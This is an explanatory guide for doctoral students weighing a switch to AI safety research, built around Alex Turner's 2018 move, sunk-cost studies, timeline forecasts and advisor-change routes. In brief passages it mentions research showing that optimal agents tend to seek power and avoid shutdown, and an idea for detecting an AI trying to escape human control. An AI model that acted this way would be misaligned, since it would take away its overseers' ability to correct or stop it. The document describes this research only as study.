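# Switching a PhD to AI safety midway through the doctorate

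## How a doctorate is organised, and how Alex Turner changed his

AI safety is research into preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Some doctoral students decide, one to four years into a degree on another topic, that they would rather work on AI safety. How hard it is to switch depends largely on who funds them and how far through the degree they are.

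A doctorate, or PhD, is a research degree that ends with a thesis, a long piece of original work that a committee of professors examines. An advisor (supervisor in Britain) is the professor who oversees the student's research and often pays the student. According to *more people getting into ai safety should do a phd*, a good advisor is more of a mentor than a boss and leaves the student free to try different things.

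PhD students in American science and engineering departments usually get their pay from a research assistantship, which the advisor funds out of a grant. The grant pays for particular work, so the student does that work and in most cases writes the thesis about it. Dropping the topic can mean losing the salary. A teaching assistantship, which pays the student to teach undergraduates, doesn't tie them to a topic. A fellowship is awarded to the student, who may be able to keep it when changing topic or advisor.

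An American PhD commonly takes five or six years, and many students enter it straight from a bachelor's degree. Courses fill much of the first two years. The student then takes a qualifying exam, which tests readiness for research, and later presents a thesis proposal to the committee for approval. Finally, the student writes the thesis and defends it before the committee. The names and order of these steps vary by department. A student who changes topic before the proposal and stays in the same department usually has the least to redo.

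In much of Europe the degree is shorter, often three or four years, because students normally arrive with a master's degree and take few further courses. Many apply for a paid post on a project whose topic the funder has already approved, which leaves little room to change topic. Advice from one system may not hold in the other. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who started and quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, includes this caveat. The pace of research also differs between fields. In biology or astrophysics, publishable results can take a whole six-year PhD, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out, while experiments in AI are quick.

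### A question about molecules

Alex Turner changed both his topic and his advisor in 2018, when he was a second-year doctoral student at Oregon State University. He described the change that year in *Swimming Upstream*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. He wrote it before starting the new work, so it records his reasons without knowledge of how the switch would turn out. In 2022, at the end of his PhD, he reviewed the years since the switch in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*.

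Turner had started his doctorate in autumn 2016 and was working on computational chemistry, which uses computers to model molecules. By January 2018 he had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He had come to think that advanced AI could put everyone in serious danger and that he was one of the people who ought to do something about it. He did not expect to do so soon, because he thought he first had to study for years to become worthy of the problem.

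Then he came across a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner was unsure of his mathematics and had not yet read any results in the field. He thought he was unlikely to get in, but he would at least learn where to direct his efforts by applying.

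He opened *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 29-page paper from 2016, to find something to propose. He expected not to understand it, but told himself to try for five minutes and chose the problem that interested him most. After about twenty minutes of thinking, he had an idea he called whitelist learning, in which an AI system learns which changes to its surroundings are acceptable and avoids the rest.

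He distrusted the idea at once, reasoning that a newcomer with so little experience had most likely repeated someone's work or missed an obvious flaw. So he tried to break it. He started from the premise that it would fail even in short-term applications, then wrote code and ran experiments, and the results supported the idea. He later called this first attempt flawed, but it had let him try the new field at very little risk. He still had his paid post in the chemistry lab, and he had found out that he enjoyed the work.

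Around this time he attended a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning and decision-making techniques. While sharing a car across Berkeley with Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, he told her how he was preparing for technical work in AI safety. She asked why, in that case, he was working on molecules. Turner admitted that he might be staying put out of habit, but doubted that he could do anything about it. Looking back, he noticed that he had been avoiding the question.

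A week later he worked through it using two of CFAR's exercises, goal factoring and internal double crux. Goal factoring means listing the aims an activity serves and looking for better ways to meet each one. Internal double crux means staging a conversation between two conflicting motives to find their underlying disagreement. He concluded that if he did nothing, he would spend four more years on research he respected but did not want to do.

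Turner's reasons for not moving were mostly about money and people. His advisor doubted the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced AI, and Turner suspected that he would not have the advisor's support for a change of area. He did not want to simply abandon the lab. He also did not know whether a second-year student could switch, or whether any professor at the university would welcome such work. Leaving meant giving up a paid research post with no promise of funding after the summer. If nobody took him on, he might have to end his studies, and he thought he was risking tens of thousands of dollars in loans. He does not mention the year and a half he had already put into chemistry, a sunk cost, as a worry.

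Soon afterwards CHAI accepted him. He was elated and also uneasy, because he thought it very easy to be reckless in such a situation.

### How he made the decision

Turner began by listing people who had experience with this kind of problem, then asked who could help him add to the list. He spoke to friends on CFAR's staff and to his university's confidential services, which are useful to a student who is still undecided and whose advisor controls their pay. He also wrote to a mailing list of people who had attended CFAR workshops. AI safety researchers around the world replied, some from universities and others from non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

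Many of these advisers already worked on AI safety or belonged to communities that took it seriously. They could tell him a lot about how to switch, but they were a poor check on whether he should. Turner partly made up for this by reading people who disagreed with him. While reading the views of people who had attended a 2017 AI conference at Asilomar, in California, he found something by the computer scientist Dan Weld that he thought was wrong, and went straight to Weld's interview. He tried to imagine what it would feel like to be himself in a world where he was totally mistaken.

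Earlier that year, Turner had read *Decisive*, a book on making better choices in life and work, because he expected to face a decision like this one. He now reread its chapter summaries. He also did a pre-mortem, an exercise in which a person imagines that a plan has already failed and asks why. He imagined that a year had passed and that moving to AI safety had been a terrible mistake. He thought of a few reasons this might happen and dealt with them, but he did not publish them.

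Turner still had to work through his own feelings. He used internal double crux again to ask how much the degree mattered to his identity, and he considered the possible bad outcomes one at a time. He also prepared himself to lose the argument with his advisor, because his goal was not to win a debate.

Turner was most troubled by the wide gap between disagreeing with an expert in private and disagreeing in person, with his career at stake if he was wrong. He accepted that most graduate students who quarrel with an advisor over something like this turn out to be mistaken and regret it. He went ahead because he believed that argument screens off authority, meaning that once a person has heard and checked an expert's reasons, the expert's standing should add little.

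A reader of the post questioned whether most such students really are mistaken, and cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expects progress to come from a student who distrusts all of Hinton's views. Neither the reader nor Turner had figures on this. Two other figures made Turner feel less alone. By his count, 1,273 AI researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's principles for AI, and a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had found that researchers on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. These are weaker evidence on whether his advisor was wrong, because signing a statement of principles takes little effort and a date for human-level AI does not settle whether safety work done in 2018 would help.

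### What came of it

The advisor took the decision better than Turner had feared. By Turner's account, the advisor argued against it, and against alignment research in general, but did not take it personally and respected that the choice was Turner's. A mathematics student making a similar move told him that the same talk had been easier with advisors who knew nothing about AI and so had no real opinion on its safety.

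Turner wrote little about how he found a new advisor. In 2022 he remembered thinking that he would "rather get expelled than not do" the CHAI internship, and said this gave him the courage to look for someone who would let him work on AI safety, "funding be damned". That sounds more impulsive than the calculated decision he had described four years earlier. The two accounts can both be true, but for a student considering the same move, it matters that CHAI, a leading research group, had already read Turner's proposal and offered him a place for the summer.

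The new advisor was Prasad Tadepalli, also at Oregon State. Turner spent the summer of 2018 working with Tadepalli and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI. The plan was to extend both whitelist learning and inverse reward design, a method in which an AI system treats the goal its designers wrote down as evidence of what they want rather than as a definitive statement of it. In 2021, Daniel Filan interviewed Turner on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. They discussed two papers, one of which Turner had written with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli.

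That paper proposed attainable utility preservation, the best known of Turner's impact measures, which are ways of stopping an AI system from causing large side effects. The designer gives the system a partial goal, such as crossing a room. For each action, the method subtracts a penalty from the system's reward. The penalty is larger the more the action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other, randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. In one test, a simulated agent could reach its target quickly by shoving a box into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer path around the box. Shoving the box changes what the agent can do later, so the penalty favours the longer path.

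Turner told Filan that when he wrote the paper, he could not explain formally why protecting random goals should protect anything people care about. That problem led to his work on power-seeking. He proved that in many simple environments, including ones where someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal to keep many options open.

Both lines of research did well by academic standards. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose a paper of his on side effects for a spotlight in 2020 and the main paper on power-seeking in 2021. He finished his doctorate in 2022, after six years. In 2018 he had expected four more years of chemistry, so the switch doesn't seem to have delayed him. Switching in his second year and staying at the same university probably helped.

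In 2019, about to enter his fourth year, Turner advised another student to work on alignment in their free time at first, make proposals that showed an ability to do original research, and only then look for money to do it full-time. He had chosen professors for his own committee who were easy to get along with and seemed open to longer-term concerns about AI.

After Oregon, he did a postdoc at CHAI and then moved to Google DeepMind. He is also a mentor at MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. His MATS page, *Alex Turner*, describes him as a research scientist at DeepMind and credits one of his MATS teams with introducing steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs.

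### What he regretted in 2022

Turner stood by the switch. He wrote in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that staying in computational chemistry would have been awful for him. Even so, much of the essay lists his mistakes, and it covers only the four years after he switched. He left out the first two years of his doctorate because they would have made the list far too long.

He began by "catching up", as he called it, because he wanted to know as much as Yudkowsky and two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly out of interest and partly because he felt in debt until he could meet them at their level. Having a list of prerequisites also spared him the discomfort of not knowing what to do next. He saw the problem with this approach only in the summer of 2021. In January 2018 he had set aside the belief that he must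 study for years to become worthy, and applied to CHAI. The belief seems to have returned as soon as he entered the field.

He had also worked hard to look smart and avoid criticism, and he worried about upvotes and about someone tearing a post apart in the comments. He gave an example of a better attitude from early 2022, when Quintin Pope brought him a new theory of alignment that started from how people acquire their values. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. He decided this was enough to justify publicising it quickly, even though he would probably look a little silly. He thought that in earlier years he would have waited until he understood every part of it, and considered the delay prudent.

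Turner had a related habit of deferring to status. When something by a well-regarded person confused him, he assumed that he was misreading it and moved on. He had left his advisor, who doubted the value of AI safety, on the principle that argument screens off authority. Oddly, he then failed for years to apply that principle to the leading figures in AI safety.

Some readers thought him too hard on himself. One, who had also done a PhD, argued that these were ordinary stages in becoming an independent researcher. Beginners who find a paper confusing have usually misunderstood it, the reader said, so it makes sense to defer a lot at first and less with experience. The reader added that by 2022 alignment research had a body of knowledge that newcomers needed, and that wanting to impress the people who had it was a decent way to learn it. The reader worried that students would take the essay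 as advice to do the opposite from the start. Turner told another commenter that studying had not been wrong, but that he had done it for the wrong reasons, and that the praise it earned him on LessWrong had made him more inclined to work for respect.

The objection is persuasive for a student in the first year or two after a switch, but it does not apply to Turner's regret about what he chose to work on. In the summer of 2019, Filan suggested that Turner put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable. He told himself his views would improve naturally if he read more papers, and went back to proving theorems on problems with clear boundaries. In 2022, he thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

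Turner had voiced doubts about impact measures by the time of the AXRP interview. He said that if a very capable AI system had a knob that set how much impact it could have, competing companies would each have a reason to turn it up a little more, and eventually one would turn it too far. He still kept working on the subject until he graduated.

Turner asked readers to imagine a future history in which people solved alignment only because of his work on power-seeking, and he found it implausible. Little research by any doctoral student would pass such a severe test. Another researcher disagreed with him about the work, commenting that a formal NeurIPS paper was far better than the older informal essays for persuading machine learning researchers that AI systems might seek power, and that others could build on its mathematics.

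Both of his spotlight papers came from the two subjects he wished he had left sooner. Someone who has just changed fields needs publications of that kind to complete a thesis and get the next job, so leaving earlier would have had a downside, which Turner did not try to estimate. His opinion of the work has since become more mixed. In October 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems he had proved for his thesis, but that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the main power-seeking paper because people might wrongly use it to predict how trained AI systems will behave.

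## Deciding whether to switch, finish the old thesis or leave

A doctoral student who would rather work on AI safety can switch topic within the degree, finish the old thesis and move afterwards, or leave the PhD and look for a job. The years already spent can't be recovered, so they aren't a reason to prefer any of these options. What the student gained in those years may still be useful, depending on the choice. A passed qualifying exam can save a switching student months of preparation if the department accepts it for the new topic, but it does little for someone who leaves. Programming and statistics skills are useful almost anywhere in AI. If a chapter needs six more weeks before it can be submitted to a journal, the student has to decide whether a publication is worth six weeks, regardless of how long the chapter has already taken. An advisor's goodwill also matters, because the student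 will need references.

It can help to imagine being handed the same position today, without having worked for it, and to ask which parts would be worth keeping.

### Why people stay too long

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports ten experiments on how past spending affects people's decisions. In one, students imagined they had bought nonrefundable $100 and $50 ski trips for the same weekend. They expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more, yet 33 of 61 chose the expensive one. In another, which used real money, the researchers randomly gave discounts to some of the first 60 people who bought $15 season tickets at a university theatre. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 for those with a discount. Over the last five plays, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

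Another experiment more closely resembles deciding whether to finish a half-written thesis. Students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. When told the company had already spent 90% of its $10 million budget, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the rest. When told it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 said they would put $1 million into such a plane. Other students, given the same scenarios, rated the plane's chance of financial success at 41% if most of the money had been spent and 34% if none had. Someone deep into a thesis may likewise overestimate how well it will turn out.

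When the airline belonged to someone else, 37 of 58 students said they would finish the plane, a smaller share than when it was their own. This gives a PhD student some reason to ask what they would tell a friend in the same position, although a similar change to the ski question made no difference. Economics students who had recently studied sunk costs did no better on the ski question than psychology students, but the effect was weaker in that experiment than in the first one, with only 61 of 181 people choosing the expensive trip.

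Most of these experiments gave undergraduates imaginary choices, and none concerned a career. The plane would also have been nearly worthless when finished, whereas a doctorate is still a qualification even if the student no longer wants to work on its subject. A student who decides to finish is not necessarily making the same mistake.

People may also be too cautious about big changes in general. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where undecided people could let a virtual coin decide for them. He collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year and surveyed the participants two and six months later. On important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose coin came up for change were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those whose coin came up against it. To estimate how the change affected the people swayed by the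 coin, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between the two groups by this difference in behaviour. By this estimate, the change made them 2.15 points happier on a ten-point scale after six months, with a standard error of 0.65. After two months, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

The gap in happiness between the two groups was only about a quarter of a point. The estimate divides this gap by the small difference in behaviour between the groups, which multiplies both the gap and any bias in the answers by nine. Two of the questions resemble a student's decision. The estimated gain was 5.2 points for quitting a job and almost exactly zero for going back to school, but both estimates are very imprecise. The participants were mostly young, male and educated, and they had volunteered to let a coin influence their decisions.

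The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours concluded in *Randomised experiment* that someone who is genuinely unsure whether to quit a job probably should. Levitt's study, on which this conclusion is based, is weaker support for a PhD student, who may have only just learned the basics of the new field six months after switching. The study also measured how happy people were rather than how useful their work became.

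### A worked comparison

Suppose a student could finish the old thesis in 1.5 years and then work full-time on AI safety. If the student switches now, learning the new field takes half a year and the degree ends three years from now. If the student leaves, they spend half a year looking for a safety job and find one with probability *p*.

The comparison counts years of safety work done before a cut-off date, after which the work no longer matters, perhaps because AI has taken over the research. A year of safety research as a student counts as *s* years of full-time work.

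| Choice | Cut-off after five years | Cut-off after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Finish, then move | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch now | 2.5*s* + 2 | 1.5*s* |
| Leave now | 4.5*p* | 1.5*p* |

Over five years, switching beats finishing if *s* is above 0.6. Over two years the threshold falls to 0.33, because a student who finishes first has only six months left for safety work. Extending the cut-off beyond three years doesn't change the threshold, because both students have graduated by then and each extra year gives both one more year of work. Someone who expects to have ten years should therefore make the same choice between switching and finishing as someone who expects thirty.

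The value of *s* depends heavily on the advisor and the topic. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, first posted in 2023, suggests that with a good mentor, environment and topic, a student's work could be as good as anything they would do elsewhere early in their career, or better. That would put *s* near 1, but it would be much lower for a student who has to work out a new field alone.

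Leaving beats finishing over five years only if *p* is above 0.78, a high threshold given 80,000 Hours' warning that these jobs can be very hard to get. The threshold is this high partly because the example gives both graduates a job on the day they finish. If a graduate also searches for half a year and succeeds with probability *q*, finishing gives 3*q* over five years and beats leaving only if the doctorate makes getting a job more than one and a half times as likely.

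The example counts all full-time safety work as equally valuable, although a doctorate may lead to more senior research. It leaves out pay, health, visas and the chance that a switched thesis will fail. It also leaves out that a student who finishes the old thesis might do some safety work in the evenings, and that one who leaves might keep searching after the first six months.

### How much AI forecasts should matter

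The cut-off date stands for the student's timelines, or estimates of when AI will become transformative. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023) argued that a person's fit with a particular PhD matters much more than timelines. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, was writing mainly for people who had not yet started a PhD.

He illustrated the point with a public forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The median date was July 2027, with a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years after he was writing. He reasoned that if work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective.

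This calculation counts a career as undamaged even if AGI arrives the day after the delay ends. Counting the lost years of work as well would bring the figure below 45%. In response to a similar worry, Lawsen said that a PhD mostly removes the least experienced years of a career. He also disagreed that a PhD is purely a delay, since students do research during it, and gave Turner's thesis as an example.

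He also thought such forecasts were too unreliable to plan around a single date. In the one he used, AGI had only a 7% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 11% chance of not arriving before 2050. The invented student can also plan for more than one date. If a two-year and a five-year cut-off are equally likely, finishing gives an average of 2 years of safety work and switching gives 2*s* + 1, so switching gives more if *s* is above 0.5.

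One reader thought Lawsen had understated the urgency, because the number of people in AI safety was growing quickly and an extra person made more difference early on. The reader estimated that a year of work at the time could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of that range would require faster growth. The reader added that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten.

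Lawsen agreed that this mattered but thought some effects pointed the other way. He expected people working just before AGI to know better what it looks like, and thought experienced research leads may become more valuable as junior researchers join the field. He also noted that dropping out of a PhD is easier than getting into one, so an enrolled student can still react if timelines shorten. But he acknowledged that if the student learns that timelines are short only when AGI arrives, it will be too late to switch. The option to leave also does little for a student who would never take it, and Arkes and Blumer's results suggest that many people would not.

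Forecasts have moved since then. In July 2026, the median on Metaculus, the forecasting site Lawsen had used, was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. The earlier date is close to Lawsen's, but his was more than four years away when he wrote, and it is now, in December 2026, only about nine months away. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a much later median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters. LEAP used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform top specialists at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times what a person costs.

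Advice from 80,000 Hours has become more urgent too. In the career review, it called transformative AI plausible by the end of the 2030s and told readers to worry less about delay than about finding the right long-term path. But in May 2026 its co-founder Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026) that forecasters he respected saw about a 10% chance of AI beginning to automate AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimated a 60% chance that this research would be automated by the end of 2028. Todd recommended taking a crash course in AI risk, asking organisations what would make one a good candidate within three months, and building a project to show them.

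Todd still did not think everyone should bet on the shortest timelines. Many of the jobs he had in mind were in operations, communications and policy, which are quicker to enter than research. According to the career review, the vast majority of research leads, who set a research direction, have PhDs. A student who wants to be a research lead therefore has more reason to stay than one who would be happy running an organisation or carrying out other people's research.

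A thesis due three years from December 2026 would be finished at the end of 2029, a year after the date in Clark's estimate. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defined automated coding as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update.

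If these forecasts are about right, a thesis of routine experiments is risky, because AI could run them all before the student finishes. Todd expected messy real-world judgement and checking AI-written code to become more valuable. That favours a thesis whose difficult part is choosing the question or judging the evidence, with chapters that are useful as soon as they come out. AI may also help the student finish the old thesis faster. If the remaining time in the example fell from 1.5 years to one, but the new thesis still took as long as before, *s* would have to exceed 0.8 for switching to be the better choice over five years.

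### Reasons to stay

Marius Hobbhahn faced a version of this decision after about a year of work in Bayesian machine learning, which represents uncertainty with probabilities. He had chosen the subject for his PhD because he thought it would help with AI safety, but he came to doubt this. He expected transformative AI to come from very large neural networks, and Bayesian methods took a lot of computation to apply to them and usually arrived years late. He also thought measuring the uncertainty of a misaligned system would not make it aligned.

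Sebastian Farquhar, who had started his own PhD for the same reason, shared many of these doubts but saw less need to abandon the subject. He told Hobbhahn that a PhD is not a career, and that by the time students become good at research, after a few years, they are writing up and about to start something else. He thought a good research role model mattered most, and had heard that Hobbhahn's advisor was one. He also expected statistics to stay useful for longer than experience with the best AI systems of the time. Farquhar warned against reading too much into recent trends, but large neural networks have remained at the centre of AI, so Hobbhahn's worry about relevance still looks justified. Farquhar's argument about training does not depend on the subject staying relevant, but it is weaker for a student who expects to have only a few years to use that training.

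Adam Gleave, who did his PhD at Berkeley and founded the alignment non-profit FAR.AI, makes a related argument in *more people getting into ai safety should do a phd*. He says that testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell within a week whether it is promising. Students who hear many such judgements learn to choose good projects themselves. He thinks it is fine for beginners to learn this by working on other people's ideas, including ones unrelated to safety.

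Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which makes that path unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI sooner. A student two years into a PhD may need only three more, because research skill carries over to a new topic. Gleave concedes that a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, so they have to learn that elsewhere, for instance at workshops or during an internship.

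### Reasons to leave

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is a student's account of quitting a German PhD. Before starting, the student had decided to review the choice later and to be ready to leave. When the time came, the student was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed that the work would have any impact. The student was already working on AI safety, so switching to a safety topic would not have solved the problem. The student argues that most academic papers change nothing and that people inside AI companies find out sooner which problems are urgent. A reader replied that anyone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get without a doctorate.

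In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), two people describe how they left American PhDs. One of them, Catherine Olsson, spent three years on computational neuroscience at New York University. She would have left after two, but the university was strict about leave, so she spent another year trying to make it work. She found the research solitary and slow, and for a long time could not say why she was unhappy. Eventually she realised she could leave without knowing the reason. She wrote to an acquaintance at OpenAI, which turned out to be hiring software engineers. Her interest in the long-term effects of AI grew mostly after she joined, so her story is mainly about leaving a PhD that didn't suit her.

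Daniel Ziegler's switch came closer to failing. He had studied computer science at MIT and done research on proving software correct, then started a machine learning PhD at Stanford to work on AI safety. He had a lot of machine learning to catch up on and no research plan of his own that he believed in. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, added to the stress, and he went on leave after two weeks. A few months later he spent six weeks preparing for an OpenAI interview and got a job on its safety team, where he could work on a plan that others had already developed.

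Ziegler's story shows how fast a strong programmer could move in 2018, but Wiblin and Harris chose their guests because the move had worked. People who leave and find nothing seldom appear on careers podcasts. Olsson said the short route reflected how things stood at the time. A student can avoid much of the risk by applying for jobs before quitting the PhD, or by taking leave as Ziegler did, if the university allows it.

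### Testing the decision cheaply

Ziegler's preparation is a good model for a first test. He and a housemate worked through one or two papers a day from a list of about 50 important ones on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, and reproduced a handful in code. A student still working on a thesis could read 40 or 50 papers in one area of AI safety over a few months, noting what each experiment showed and what to try next. For theoretical work, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic, then the same amount of time trying to come up with new ideas on it. A student who dreads the second part may not be suited to theoretical research.

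A small project, such as reproducing a machine learning paper, tests more. Google DeepMind's safety team had a rule of thumb, quoted in the career review, that anyone who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing. AI now does much of this coding, so a reproduction is weaker evidence of the student's ability. The student learns more by changing the experiment, predicting the result and, if the prediction is wrong, finding out why. It is worth asking a researcher in the field whether the paper is a good choice before spending more than 100 hours on it. A finished project also gives the student a rough idea of *s*, because it shows how much safety research they can do with the help they have.

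A summer internship is the fullest test, and the student can usually keep their place in the PhD while doing it. Turner applied for his internship at CHAI while he still had his post in the chemistry lab. A student who needs publications soon may be better off interning in an ordinary machine learning group, since 80,000 Hours warns that work from safety internships can be harder to publish and that mentoring may be more limited.

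## Changing the topic with the same advisor or with a new one

A student who switches to AI safety doesn't always need a new advisor or a completely new topic. The table lists five routes, from least to most disruptive. It usually makes sense to try the smaller changes first, because a student who fails to get a safety chapter approved can still look for another advisor, while resigning from a lab may be impossible to undo.

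| Route | Who has to agree | What the student may lose | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframe the present topic | The advisor | Very little | Only the introductions of the papers change |
| Add a safety chapter | The advisor, and often the committee | Months of work on the old topic | Grant deadlines keep pushing the chapter back |
| Add a co-advisor or outside collaborator | Both supervisors, and the department if the role is official | Some control over direction and authorship | Meetings lapse, or the two supervisors want different theses |
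| Change advisor within the department | The new advisor and the department | Salary, the old project, perhaps a good reference | Nobody suitable has both space and money |
| Transfer to another university | The new university and the new advisor | Courses and exams, often a year or more | The new advisor's plans turn out to differ from the student's |

The formal rules are in the department's graduate handbook. They vary between departments, so a friend's experience elsewhere is not a safe guide. The student needs to find out who approves a change of advisor, how long a student can stay enrolled without an advisor, whether a professor from another department can supervise, and whether a passed exam or approved proposal still counts after a change of topic. In American departments, the person to ask is usually the director of graduate studies, a professor who oversees the doctoral programme.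 If a funder approved the original project, it may also have to approve the change.

### Staying with the present advisor

Reframing only works if the present topic is already close to AI safety. Turner could not have reframed research on molecules, but a student in machine learning may need to change little. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, made this point in November 2021 on a panel hosted by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. He thought that many professors working on neural networks, AI policy or fairness were already doing relevant research, and that an explicit safety paper differed from theirs mainly in framing and emphasis.

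A student who already works on anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system meets something unlike its training data, could move to a safety version of the topic with the same advisor and much of the same code. Typical methods check only whether the input is unusual. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said he wanted someone to try detecting unusual processing inside the model, which might reveal that an AI system had started trying to escape human control. However, if the student would have run the same experiments without any interest in safety, the project has changed only in name.

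Quintin Pope, who later brought Turner his theory about human values, chose a topic close to alignment from the start. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he enrolled there in 2019 because alignment interested him, and worked with Xiaoli Fern on how language systems classify text. They studied how tiny edits to a film review could change a system's classification from positive to negative, and published a paper on this at a 2021 conference. Pope kept writing about alignment alongside this work, and in 2023 he won a $50,000 essay prize for arguing against one prominent theory of how AI could turn against people. The research also made him less worried about AI, and by 2024 he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. A student planning to reorganise a whole degree around AI risk should allow for a similar change of mind.

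A safety chapter needs more from the advisor, who has to let the student spend perhaps a year on something the lab doesn't otherwise do. It helps to pick a subject that needs little computing power. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* drew a question from a reader about how serious this limit was, and its author called it a medium-sized problem. Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a bigger budget then has to like it enough to try it on a large one. The limit matters less for designing benchmarks, theory, interpretability (working out how a model computes its answers) and red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave). Even so, the author had regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

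If the advisor is willing but can't judge work on AI, an outside expert can help. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a master's thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, which its author wrote at a school of international affairs where nobody on the faculty knew much about AI. The supervisor insisted on an external expert to help him assess the thesis, and the student found one, Ben Bucknall, through Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The student finished the thesis but did not think it was very good.

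A doctoral student needs that kind of help for years. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI discussed independent researchers in *more people getting into ai safety should do a phd*. He thought most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months probably wouldn't be enough. A collaborator who can't spare that much time may still be a useful reader, but the student should not count on them as a second advisor. Distance matters less, since Casper had worked on two papers with a co-author he had never met.

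### Moving to another advisor or university

A student who changes advisor within a department stays enrolled and can often keep their exam results. However, the new advisor must have room for another student, and may not even if the student's idea interests them. In *Conversation with Prof. Owolabi Legunsen on Research Fit*, Wu (2026) describes asking about a switch as a first-year doctoral student at Cornell. Wu's background was in software, but their current advisor's group had moved towards designing hardware. Legunsen, a professor in another department, ruled it out because he already had six doctoral students, when his normal capacity was four, and thought taking a seventh would be unfair to everyone.

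He also doubted that Wu needed to move. Either the group had no place for Wu's skills, or Wu and the advisor hadn't found it yet, and he thought the second was more common. He told Wu to keep trying different problems and to look for ideas the advisor might like during an upcoming internship at Amazon. His own first paper came only in the third year of his PhD. This is good advice when a student and an advisor want similar things but can't find a project. It would have helped Turner less, because his advisor doubted that the research he wanted to do was worth doing.

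Shah moved later in his degree than Turner did. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he was a doctoral student from 2014 to 2020 and started out in program synthesis, which means getting computers to write programs automatically. He moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year because he had become convinced that it was "really important for us to build safe, aligned AI", according to his biography in the Machine Ethics Podcast's *AI alignment with Rohin Shah*. He had probably met people with that concern before then, since he used to run student groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

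By December 2018, when the Future of Life Institute interviewed him for *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah was in his fifth year and working with three professors, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. His new subject was inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who picks an apple over an orange may like apples, or may like oranges and be terrible at getting what they like, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. Shah tried to get around this by having a neural network learn people's systematic mistakes along with their goals. With some added assumptions, such as that people are often close to rational, this method did somewhat better in simplified settings than one that assumed people never make mistakes. He told the interviewer that the results weren't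 great and that he had become less optimistic about the whole approach.

More than a year after the move, Shah's work on this problem had produced a modest result and a lot of doubt. He still finished his PhD about two years later, within the usual six years, so the three years he had spent before joining CHAI probably delayed him by a year at most. But he had joined a group set up for this research, with three professors to turn to. He told Wiblin and Harris that he "was lucky", because CHAI had been basically the only place to do a safety PhD. According to Wiblin, he now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind.

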